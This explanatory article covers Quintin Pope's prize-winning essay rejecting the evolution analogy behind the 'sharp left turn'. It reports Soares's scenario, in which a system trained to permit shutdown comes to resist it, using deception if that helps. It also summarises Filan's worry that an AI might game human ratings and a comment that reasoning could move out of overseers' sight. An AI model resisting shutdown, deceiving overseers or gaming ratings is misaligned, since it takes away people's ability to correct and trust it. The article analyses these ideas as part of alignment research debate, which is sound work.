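# Quintin Pope's prize-winning essay "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn"

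## The prize, and the argument the essay attacked

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the rise of humans gives no reason to expect AI systems to gain abilities suddenly while their alignment fails. Alignment here means the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. The essay appeared on 11 April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running debate about AI risk. On 29 September 2023 it won a first prize of $50,000 in the AI Worldviews Contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded work on AI safety since 2015.

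The sharp left turn is a predicted point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the scenario in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He supported it partly with the evolution analogy, an inference from how natural selection produced humans to how training will produce advanced AI. Pope argued against this inference.

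### The contest

Open Philanthropy opened the contest in March 2023 and closed it on 31 May. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), Schukraft and Favaloro described it as the successor to a defunct competition run by another grantmaker, the Future Fund. The new prizes were much smaller. Open Philanthropy hoped, in part, that people who had begun essays for the Future Fund would publish them.

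Entrants had to address one of two questions. The first was how likely it is that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043. Open Philanthropy defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do almost any economically or strategically valuable task for no more than a human would cost. The second was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, if AGI arrives by 2070. Pope's essay bears on the second question.

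The judges were employees and contractors of Open Philanthropy, according to its *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants would not write for one judge's beliefs, but it published the spread of their views. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% for the probability of AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for the probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070.

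One or two judges first screened each entry, without knowing its author, to check that it was a good-faith attempt. The panel then picked at least 24 finalists, and up to eight judges chose the winners from these. They scored each essay from 0 to 10 on how much it changed a judge's beliefs about AGI's arrival or dangers (67% of the total) and from 0 to 10 on how much it clarified the underlying concepts (33%).

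At the launch, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to this design. He argued that Open Philanthropy's staff held strong and unusual views about AI, and that a broader panel, more representative of the field, would give the result more credibility. Open Philanthropy replied that it had considered outside judges but decided against them because the purpose was to update its own thinking, which outsiders could not easily judge on its behalf. That is reasonable for a funder that wants advice, but it means the prize reflects what one organisation's staff found useful rather than the judgement of the wider field.

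Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) reports that the contest drew 135 submissions. The other first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within thirty years. David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won the two second prizes of $37,500 each. Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI will by default only pretend to be aligned, and Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the frequency of comparable events. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won the third prizes of $25,000 each, Cohen for an essay on the safety of AI that learns by imitation and Bates for one on how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk. The six prizes came to $225,000, which Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*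 (2023) lists as an August 2023 grant. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's founding donors.

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a 2022 tournament in which participants forecast existential risks. Schukraft called those results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI, higher praise than he gave any of the six essays. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving (2025).

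### What the prize did and did not signify

The judges did not endorse every argument or conclusion in the winning essays, and they often found some of an essay's arguments much more compelling than others. They liked some entries for arguing clearly for conclusions they rejected, because a clear argument is easier to answer. Schukraft added in the announcement that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

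Schukraft went further in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. When a reader asked whether the choice of winners meant that Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, he answered that the organisation had no single view, and that even for the judges he would not read the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". The panel had looked for the best challenges to its own outlook, so the winners were predictably more sceptical of AI risk than the panel was. His answer is slightly at odds with a scoring rule that gave two-thirds of the marks for changing judges' beliefs. They are consistent if the winning essays changed some judges' views somewhat, on particular points, and did so more than the other 129 entries.

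Nobody outside the panel can tell which points those were, because Open Philanthropy published no assessment of the individual essays. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complained in the same discussion that readers could not know which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had mostly rejected. Pope's essay makes several separate claims, about human history, how AI training works and how well alignment methods will hold up, and the award does not show that the judges accepted any particular one of them.

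The prize did bring the essay closer scrutiny. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit and Mowshowitz both wrote replies and gave the first prize as their reason, Mowshowitz in the opening line of *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023).

### Soares's argument

The post Pope was answering is short, and Soares presented it more as a summary of his position than as a defence of it. He wrote it with help from Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, and said he was not very happy with the result. Steven Byrnes (2025) notes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that the post elaborates on a slightly older idea from *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder.

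Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that performs well in conditions very different from those of its training. He expects it to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the entire world more or less on its own. He thinks it will probably not need specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

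Soares expects ability to spread this widely because an AI learns the same lessons from very different tasks. On any task, it does better if its beliefs are accurate and its reasoning is useful, and a simple logical structure underlies what counts as accurate and useful. He compares this to arithmetic, where a few laws lie behind endless separate facts about pooling and dividing apples. He pictures good thinking as an "attractor well", a hollow that many kinds of training push a system into. Once the system starts to slide in, its abilities improve even in domains where it had no practice.

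Accurate beliefs and good planning are about equally useful for any goal, so a system can acquire both without its goal coming any closer to the one its developers intended. In Soares's terms, what the AI is optimizing for is a "free parameter" of the well, and nothing pulls it toward human preferences as strongly as experience corrects false beliefs. The whole argument depends on this asymmetry, because if something did pull goals into place that firmly, a leap in ability would pose no special threat to alignment.

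Soares adds that the slide toward greater capability actively undermines alignment. An AI can better achieve almost any goal if it keeps operating, and a more capable AI can work this out for itself. He expects this reasoning to override a trained readiness to accept shutdown.

He illustrates the sequence with an invented company, OpenMind, whose researchers train AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue an objective described in plain English. The researchers also train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, as a stand-in for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as a stand-in for avoiding large-scale damage. The systems also learn to answer moral questions correctly. The researchers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking, the error of convincing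 itself that bad situations are unlikely, carries over well because it taught the system to think accurately. Its training to permit shutdown fails, and the system begins to resist shutdown, using deception if that helps.

On this view, good behaviour before the turn is little evidence of good behaviour after it. Soares said in advance that he would not be reassured by language models that handle moral questions as well as other questions. He observed that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but that this is hardly a reason to think a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be likelier than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive. He recognised that this could make his theory seem unfalsifiable. He replied that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine it, and that perhaps AI systems could too, if they passed certain thresholds of ability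 without a sharp left turn, though he could not say beforehand which thresholds. He also conceded that people already had most of the early evidence he expected, so those who were sceptical in 2022 would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. That makes it hard for him to persuade anyone, and it makes the historical example of humans more important to his case.

When Soares described the sharp left turn, he had in mind intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Readers often confuse this with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself and the gains compound. Soares allowed that this is one way the turn could happen, but humans outstrip every other animal without the understanding or control of their own minds that they would need to improve themselves this way.

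### His two uses of evolution

Human evolution enters the argument at two separate places, and an objection to one of them need not touch the other.

Soares used evolution in one argument about ability, to answer people who told him that no small team could pull far ahead because a larger body, such as a government, would already have an AI nearly as good. He pointed to evolution as the only real case of intelligence developing that anyone can examine. Natural selection worked on animals continuously, but the arrival of *Homo sapiens* put a sharp kink in the curves for airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. With their machines, humans far exceed all other animals on all three.

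The other use concerns goals, and Soares called it the central analogy. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not reason about fitness. Modern humans can, but they have not made it their aim. They invented contraception, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with fitness calculations. Soares notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to make a similar change to their appetites. Drives that had served fitness tolerably well stopped tracking it once intelligence grew, and he expects trained-in alignment to fail similarly as AI systems become more capable.

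In both uses, evolution serves as an actual case in which, on Soares's reading, the attractor-well argument came true. It is not a logical premise of the argument, which someone could accept or reject without knowing any biology. If Pope is right about evolution, the sharp left turn is still possible but loses its only precedent.

Soares himself listed the usual objections to the example: that natural selection is not a very intelligent optimizer, that humans may not have risen so sharply above evolutionary trends, and that their advantage may have been "simply the invention of culture", in which case nothing that grows up inside an existing culture could outdo it. He declined to argue the matter there, saying only that refusing to believe in the hard problem was a sure way to fail to tackle it. Pope's essay, a year later, is largely a detailed version of the objection about culture.

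The analogy remained in use after the exchange. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book that building superhuman AI would by default lead to a loss of human control. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* notes that the book repeatedly returns to biological evolution, and the reviewer suspects that the comparison hides more than it reveals.

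### Terms used in the dispute

Pope and his critics describe both evolution and AI training as optimization, a process that repeatedly changes something so that it scores better by some measure. They distinguish two levels of optimization, and call the slower process, which shapes a learner, the outer optimizer. For brains, this is natural selection, which alters a species' genes slightly each generation. In the disputed analogy, the outer optimizer for AI is gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error.

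Pope uses "inner optimizer" to mean the learning process that the outer optimizer builds, such as the brain's own learning, and not the mind or values that this learning produces. Readers who take the term to mean a scheming mind inside the network will misread him.

Within-lifetime learning is what an animal's brain learns between birth and death. Cultural transmission passes learned knowledge to the next generation by means other than genes, as when a parent teaches a child to make a tool. A resource overhang is a large amount of wasted learning capacity or computing power that some change could suddenly bring into use. Pope and his critics disagree about whether human ancestors had such an overhang and whether AI developers have one now.

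A fast takeoff is a very rapid rise in AI abilities, whether or not alignment fails at the same time. Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible, and his essay describes two ways it could happen, so he and Soares do not disagree about whether AI could advance quickly. Autonomous learning is open-ended improvement by a system that generates, judges and accumulates its own ideas without new data from outside. The standard example in a narrow domain is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself.

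## Pope's case that AI training lacks what made humans take off

Pope accepts that human abilities rose very suddenly by evolutionary standards. He attributes the rise to humans finding a way to keep some of what each generation had learned, which other animals lose when they die, rather than to a sudden large improvement in the brain. AI developers do not throw learning away on that scale, so he sees no comparable gain available to them.

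### What culture changed

The essay begins by comparing a generation of animals with a generation of humans. Animals learn throughout their lives, taking many billions of small learning steps between them. When they die, everything they learned is lost. Only their genes carry over, and the species' mix of genes shifts slightly because some animals left more offspring than others.

Unlike other animals, humans pass a fraction of what they have learned to the next generation through culture, so their children have better material to learn from. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a new network on the outputs of an older one.

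This matters so much because learning within a lifetime is far faster than genetic change. Pope estimates the gap by supposing that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

- 2 updates × about 631 million seconds ≈ 1.26 billion updates per person per generation.
- If 1 in 10,000 of these enters the lasting stock of culture, about 126,000 persist.
- Natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster.

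The conclusion does not depend on the exact fraction. If only one update in a million persisted, culture would still advance about 1,260 times faster than genes. The two would advance at the same rate only if about one update in 1.26 billion persisted.

However, the estimate counts updates, not information. It treats one change in one brain as equal to a generation's change in the genes of a whole species. Pope thinks this, if anything, favors natural selection, because the brain is probably the better learner, but he doesn't measure how well either one learns. The 1 in 10,000 figure is also an assumption. The arithmetic makes a very large gap plausible but doesn't establish its size.

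In Pope's account, the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly as they grew larger or more efficient, but the improvement mattered little until culture let learning accumulate. Humans then began to use a huge capacity that had been going to waste. Pope thinks the smooth improvement is a better guide to AI than the sudden jump that followed, because developers want to know what happens when they enlarge a network or make its training more efficient. Critics dispute parts of this history, including whether culture alone explains the jump.

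### The conditional and the exploding cars

Pope's central claim is that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then evolution should play no part in forecasts of how fast AI will develop. He excludes it even as an illustration of a more general tendency.

He explains this with a story about cars. Engineers want to build very reliable cars, and none of their prototypes has ever caught fire. Someone warns that more powerful versions will tend to explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers find that "insane space clowns" ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can avoid this fault by not using landmines, and they have no reason to believe in a general factor of "explodeyness" that affects all carmakers.

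Pope adds that copying EVO-Inc.'s safety lessons could even mislead the engineers. Going by its crash records, they would put armour between the driver and the wheels to stop flying fragments, which would not keep an ordinary fuel tank from igniting. The engineers may well face real dangers, but they have to find them by studying their own cars.

The conditional is easy to accept in the story because both conditions are obviously true there. Everyone knows what a landmine does and that a normal car doesn't have one. The causes of the human jump are much less certain, so someone who thinks Pope's account is probably right, but not certainly, should give evolution less weight as evidence, but still some.

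To repeat the human case, according to Pope, an AI developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimizer whose training objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has.
3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

Each condition corresponds to a fact about brains. A brain learns by predicting its senses and responding to built-in rewards, neither of which refers to inclusive genetic fitness. The brain makes about a billion updates for each generation of natural selection. Natural selection cannot intervene during an animal's life if the animal is learning the wrong thing. Pope thinks no sane developer would copy this arrangement, even one who cared only about ability, because it wastes so much computing power. He also thinks it would be hard to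 create by accident. A developer who suspected it could look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer does.

In later comments on Pope's essay, one reader asked whether long chains of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, now come close to meeting these conditions. Another reader thought not, because training can adjust the model based on what it wrote along the way, whereas natural selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. This reader added that the model keeps its representation of human values from one chain to the next, while each animal starts over. But the same reader expected developers to move away from reasoning in human language, which would make the reasoning harder to supervise.

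### Why Pope sees no overhang in AI training

Pope thinks gradient descent is much more like the learning in a brain than like natural selection. Gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking, while natural selection shapes a learning process that then produces a mind. A closer counterpart to natural selection would be an outer process that tried millions of training methods, ran each one for billions of steps, made a small change to the method and then deleted everything the networks had learned.

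Developers could divide their computing power among millions of tiny models, but they get better results from training one big one. Pope thinks they have therefore already made the change that culture made for humans. He cites GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI tuned its methods on small models and predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computing power as the final training run.

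Later figures suggest that Pope exaggerated how much goes into the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. Their estimates for roughly the following year were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

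These spending figures don't test Pope's guess about GPT-4 directly, because they cover far more than the tuning of one model. They do show that most of the money goes to work other than final runs, but total spending was only about 4 to 10 times the spending on those runs, far less than a billion times. Denain and Wu note that the gap in computation is probably smaller, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Companies also run experiments partly to learn what to do in the final run, so the work is not lost in the way an animal's learning is.

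Pope concedes that developers usually train each new model from scratch, which discards the computation used to train earlier ones. He replies that reusing it would not help much, because each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing the computation from all the earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest model's total. Even if each model used only twice as much, perfect reuse would at most double the total.

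He also draws on experiments with nested learning loops, which resemble natural selection and brains more closely than ordinary training does. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted networks that could learn a new task from a few examples. In their method, MAML, a network starts each task i from shared parameters θ. The inner loop takes one or more steps of gradient descent on a few examples. With a single step, the adapted parameters are

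θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the error on the task and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop then tests the adapted networks on fresh examples and changes the shared starting point to reduce their combined error:

θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′)

where β sets the size of the outer step. The outer loop thus improves a learner according to how well it performs after learning, much as natural selection does. By Pope's count, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computing power than the outer one.

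Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested how much of this inner learning the method needs. They removed the inner loop from every layer of the network except the last, and then from the last layer as well. The table gives the network's accuracy at sorting small pictures from the MiniImageNet dataset into five kinds of object, after seeing one or five examples of each.

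| Inner loop in training | Inner loop in testing | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network (MAML) | Whole network | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Last layer only | Last layer only | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Last layer only | None | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| None | None | 38.3% | 43.0% |
| Untrained network | None | 32.9% | 43.2% |

Most of the inner loop was unnecessary. Networks that adapted only their last layer did about as well as the full method, and each training step ran 1.7 times faster on average. Raghu and colleagues concluded that the outer loop had already learned features that worked for new tasks, so the inner loop had little left to learn.

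Pope slightly overstates the result when he writes that similar performance was possible "even by getting rid of the inner loop entirely", which was true only at test time. When the researchers also left the loop out of training, accuracy with five examples fell to the level of an untrained network. His main point still holds, because a very small inner loop was enough. But these were small networks on simple benchmarks, and their inner loops learned very little, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if an inner learner were as capable as a brain.

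### Two ways a fast takeoff could still happen

Pope's argument doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, and he describes two ways one could happen. First, AIs could contribute to AI research, which would produce better AIs that contribute more. He expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AIs contribute more than humans do. Second, AIs could gather and refine their own training data. For example, a system trying to improve at bioengineering might collect and analyse biological data in a very fast cycle and overtake human scientists.

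Both processes feed the products of one round into the next, as culture does. But Pope thinks it matters that neither is the mechanism behind the human jump, and he gives four differences.

The takeoff would be less abrupt, because neither process would suddenly release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. It would also be easier to manage, because researchers already have AI systems that explore and learn as they go, and regularly find new ways to make AI more capable, so they can study the risks of both in advance.

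He also expects the gains to be less general. Human abilities became broad because people kept extending what they could learn from, largely through science, not because of a small change to the brain. Without the evolution analogy, he sees no reason to expect a sudden leap across many domains unless the training data expand to cover them. He expects alignment methods to mostly keep working through jumps of either kind.

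Pope defended the claim about generality in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP (2023). He said that people who worked out how to edit genes with CRISPR did not learn from that how to build molecular machines, because each field needs its own data. Filan objected that people also learn general skills that help everywhere, such as how to do science well. Pope agreed that AIs will eventually learn from data better than humans do, but thought they would still need experiments beyond those humans have run.

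Filan's objection is close to Soares's idea that good reasoning is useful everywhere, and Pope's reply does not fully answer it. The need for new data limits how fast an AI can master a field, but an AI that is unusually good at learning could still improve in many fields in quick succession, especially where data already exist or are easy to collect.

### Whether alignment would carry over

Pope also rejects Soares's argument from human goals. He considers humans' indifference to inclusive genetic fitness a poor example of a trained system going wrong in a new environment. Developers worry that a system trained in one setting will behave differently when deployed in another. But a person born today learns from today's world and its rewards, rather than being trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the present one. Ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs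 of similar learning systems, and systems trained on different data will naturally differ.

The distinction is useful, but it applies only to a single system that has finished training. A developer who trains a successor from scratch on different data is in the same position as natural selection was, with a similar learning system and a new environment. Unlike natural selection, the developer can observe the successor and correct it.

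Pope had already criticized the analogy. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) argued that the way individual people acquire values is much better evidence about AI than the way evolution shaped the species. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not differ in how much they valued it, and natural selection can act only on differences. In the prize essay, Pope says human learning is more informative about AI than evolution is, but he calls that a "stupidly low bar" and does not think human learning is very informative.

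For AI-driven research, Pope draws on current engineering rather than history, listing eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability. The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites text it then trains on. The advances include better rules for matching a model's size to the amount of training data, a system that looks up documents as it writes (RETRO), and ways to train across many chips with little memory.

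Pope expects no "catastrophic interference" between any of the alignment techniques and any of the eleven advances, but he does expect some problems. Switching to RETRO, for instance, might change which settings work best for human feedback, and would give researchers one more component to analyse. He thinks ordinary engineering can fix such problems, particularly if developers try to avoid them. The developers of the eleven advances had made no special effort to keep older alignment techniques working.

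Pope made a forecast about the 88 possible pairs of eight techniques and eleven advances, but he did not test them. He suggested that researchers pick a technique and an advance at random and measure whether the advance makes the technique less effective, and he called such measurements very important. Even if the technique remained effective in all 88 pairs, that would not address much of Soares's argument. Soares predicts failure when a system becomes far more capable than its predecessors, whereas most of the advances make training more efficient or more stable.

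Pope makes one major exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the parts of a network do, and a new design may have different parts. For example, methods that work on the networks once standard for images may not work on transformers, the design behind most language models. This makes him more sceptical of interpretability as a way to align AI, though he values it as a source of evidence about how training works.

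In the AXRP interview, Pope made a bolder claim, that alignment generalizes further than ability does. He said that nobody knows which proteins would start the construction of a molecular factory, but everybody knows the factory shouldn't take any people apart. Moreover, an AI can learn a skill only if something in its training separates good attempts from bad ones, such as the rules in chess or a large stock of data in protein folding. Pope thinks people could often use the same information to judge the AI's plans.

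Filan objected that people can misjudge plans, and that an AI might learn to win high ratings instead of doing what people want. Pope agreed that training favours whatever people rate highly. He doubted that this would lead an AI to try to seize control of the ratings, because he expected a network to repeat the kinds of thinking that earned high ratings in training.

Pope also informally tested OpenAI's models with a scenario in which an AI is considering experimental brain surgery on a person and simulates the result. The simulated patient says they would never have agreed beforehand but are now delighted, and urges the AI to operate on the real person. Two early models accepted this, a later one was unsure, and GPT-4 recognised the drastic change in the patient's preferences as a warning sign. This suggests that judgement improved along with ability, but it is weak evidence about alignment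 because a system can identify the right answer without being motivated to act on it.

Pope worries more about AIs that refine their own data than about AIs that do research. Most current models, he writes, get their values and goals much more from their data than from their design. A new training algorithm would hardly change how nice a language model is, but new data could. If a system repeatedly selects its own training data, its values might move away from human values.

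He still thinks the risk is manageable. Training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. Developers already train on an enormous variety of internet text, and if particular subsets of it could easily ruin alignment, current techniques would not work as well as they do. He is less sure about indirect effects that build up over time, as when developers train new models on the outputs of old ones. This was already becoming popular by April 2023, and Constitutional AI, one of the eight alignment techniques he lists, depends on it. He grants that this route to a fast takeoff is more like human culture than the other one. But he sees no vast store of wasted learning that it could put to use, and he expects an AI's progress in a new field to slow until it can run new experiments there.

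## The dispute over what human evolution shows

Pope's case depends on knowing why human capabilities grew so quickly. Kulveit argues in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) that nobody knows this well enough. Mowshowitz argues that knowing it would not make evolution irrelevant to AI.

The two critics hold different views on the sharp left turn. Mowshowitz defends something close to it, because he expects every known alignment technique to break if AI ability increases enough. Kulveit agrees with Pope that people should not draw strong conclusions from human evolution, including about sudden jumps, but he objects that Pope's essay draws a strong conclusion too.

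### Whether other animals waste what they learn

Kulveit calls Pope's account of learning lost between generations something between "speculative" and "wrong". He argues that passing on what a parent has learned is so useful that many ways of doing it have evolved. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. With so many ways to pass on learning, it would be odd if a vast amount had still been lost.

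Kulveit's main example is the mirror neuron, a brain cell that fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. About 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex are mirror neurons, and Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys have a large capacity to learn by imitation. The evidence is indirect, since a monkey may recognise an action without being able to learn a new skill from it. Kulveit invites readers to estimate how much information monkeys could pass on this way but gives no figure.

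Pope replied that these channels are "at rough saturation", meaning that they already carry about as much as they can. He used a graph to show how a full channel differs from a culture that keeps accumulating information, but simple algebra can show the same thing. Suppose that after n generations a species' genes hold G(n) units of useful information. A full channel adds a fixed amount c, so the total is G(n) + c. Each generation starts ahead of where its genes alone would put it, but the species improves only as fast as its genes do. If culture also adds k new units in every generation and loses none, the total becomes G(n) + c + kn. If k is large, culture soon contributes far more than the genes.

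Kulveit was not persuaded that the channels already carry as much as they can. He thought mirror neurons could probably supply as much as a monkey's brain is able to learn, and that animals pass on little because passing on more would not be worth it. On this view, human ancestors came to transmit more because something had made extra learning more valuable to them. He suggested that this change may have been culture itself. Once each piece of culture produced, on average, more than one copy of itself in other brains, ideas could spread, vary and compete. In his account, this began a second evolutionary search, much faster than the genetic one, that led to the use of fire, symbolic communication and trade.

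Kulveit illustrates how abrupt this could be by imagining a fantasy world where anyone who exactly repeats a certain 128-bit string, which holds only as much information as 16 characters of plain text, can cast a spell that raises their evolutionary fitness by 50%. Human ancestors might have been able to transmit far more than this for millions of years and gained nothing until somebody found the right string. Kulveit argues that nobody can rule out that culture began this way, though he does not claim it did. He adds that a process held up by one small missing piece is more prone to sudden jumps than one that slowly widens a channel for transmitting information.

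Language is the obvious real-world candidate for the missing piece. Kulveit compares it to modems, which suddenly let an old telephone line carry much more data over the same wires.

Pope answered that he had not set out to explain why humans in particular advanced so rapidly. He said a resource overhang may have been necessary but not sufficient, and named other likely conditions, such as paying attention to other members of one's species and not living entirely in water. He argued that any complete explanation would still include the overhang, so a similar jump should not be expected in an AI industry without one.

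Kulveit thought this made the claim safer but vaguer, and asked whether the energy stored in wood would count as an overhang too. The question matters because if any unused resource counts, it is hard to be confident that AI has none. Pope's conclusion needs the narrower claim that human ancestors were wasting *learning*, and that they could not have taken off otherwise.

### What animal cultures and stone tools show

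Research published since the exchange partly supports each of them. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal cultures, parental effects and epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how genes work rather than in the genes themselves. It concludes that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives leafcutter ants as an example. A new queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically different from the wild kind. Humpback whales' songs also spread between groups and grow more complex.

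Kulveit was therefore right that other animals do not start from nothing in each generation. But Morgan found that their cultures, like epigenetic inheritance and parental effects, eventually run into limits and stop developing. This finding closely resembles Pope's picture of full channels.

Morgan and Feldman's preferred explanation fits Pope's argument less well. They considered seven possible reasons for the power of human culture and settled on its open-endedness, meaning that it can keep accumulating indefinitely. They suggest that this has a basis in how people think. To make his sons' breakfast, for example, Morgan fetches the pots, measures the ingredients, cooks them and serves the food, and each step contains further steps that he has to do in the right order. Other animals may find it hard to imagine such long sequences, or goals within goals.

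If so, human culture kept growing because human minds could do something that other minds could not. Pope had denied that the brain's learning suddenly became much better or more general. The new ability might have developed slowly, which would be consistent with his claim, but someone who shares Soares's view would also expect to find a modest mental change with enormous consequences. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still describes the uniqueness of human cumulative culture as debated.

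Research on why advanced cumulative culture is so rare also offers an answer to Kulveit's suspicion that evolution would not leave so large a benefit unused. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal's theme issue, describes models by Denton and colleagues that suggest there are several barriers to such culture. A commenter on Kulveit's post described one such barrier: a culture has to last for generations before it gives much advantage, but animals will not maintain it unless it already gives them one.

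Stone tools give some idea of when humans got past the barriers. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated toolmaking was in different periods. They first estimated what toolmakers could manage without building on earlier generations' work, using the tools of other primates and experiments with inexperienced people and random flaking. They then counted the steps needed to make ancient tools. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports these ranges:

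| Period | Steps | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Overlapping and slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Far above at the upper end |

The long first period resembles Pope's full channel. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost their skill. The toolmakers may have passed it on for more than a million years while their tools became hardly any more complex. However, these tools were simple enough for individuals to invent, so some groups may have reinvented them.

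The later dates are harder for Pope to explain. Cumulative culture seems to have begun some 300,000 years before *Homo sapiens*, and another commenter on Kulveit's post argued that even our own species made only modest progress at first. The commenter thought a better candidate for a sharp left turn was farming, which began about 12,000 years ago and arose independently in six places. They guessed that human brains had become better organised by then, though skulls had stayed much the same size.

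That guess is speculative, but the delay of almost 590,000 years between the rise in tool complexity and the first farms needs explaining. Pope can say that growth which builds on itself looks slow at first, or that farming had to wait for other conditions. Either answer could be true, but both imply that we cannot predict from the size of the overhang when a jump will come or how sharp it will be.

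The record does not favour a sudden improvement in the brain either. *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) considers why culture changed so much faster after handaxes disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, and finds both main explanations unconvincing, including the idea that the brain gained a new ability. A new ability gained around 100,000 years ago would explain why signs of modern behaviour appear in Africa soon afterwards, but not why they vanish between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and later return.

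Other work suggests there was no single cause. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed how people would have had to teach 103 skills and practices from the Paleolithic, the earliest and longest part of the Stone Age. They concluded that new practices and more complex ways of teaching developed together. By 600,000 years ago, people could probably explain things openly, perhaps with both gestures and speech. The period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was a tipping point for modern language.

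Bodies changed along with culture. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, describes how cutting food with stone tools reduced the need for chewing, which allowed smaller teeth and jaws, which made people more dependent on tools. Pope separates a smooth improvement in brains from a jump caused by culture, but this is difficult when so many changes reinforced each other. Kulveit had warned that some ten thousand generations of evolution in a world shaped by culture have hidden much of the evidence, and that an unusual trait in modern humans need not have started the process. He gave the example of chihuahuas, which differ greatly from wolves, but not because their ancestors had "an overhang of loyalty and harmlessness".

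The evidence supports Pope's distinction between cultures that level off and one that keeps growing. But it does not show that the loss of learning between generations explains the jump in human capabilities well enough to establish the premise his argument depends on.

### Whether the human case can count for nothing

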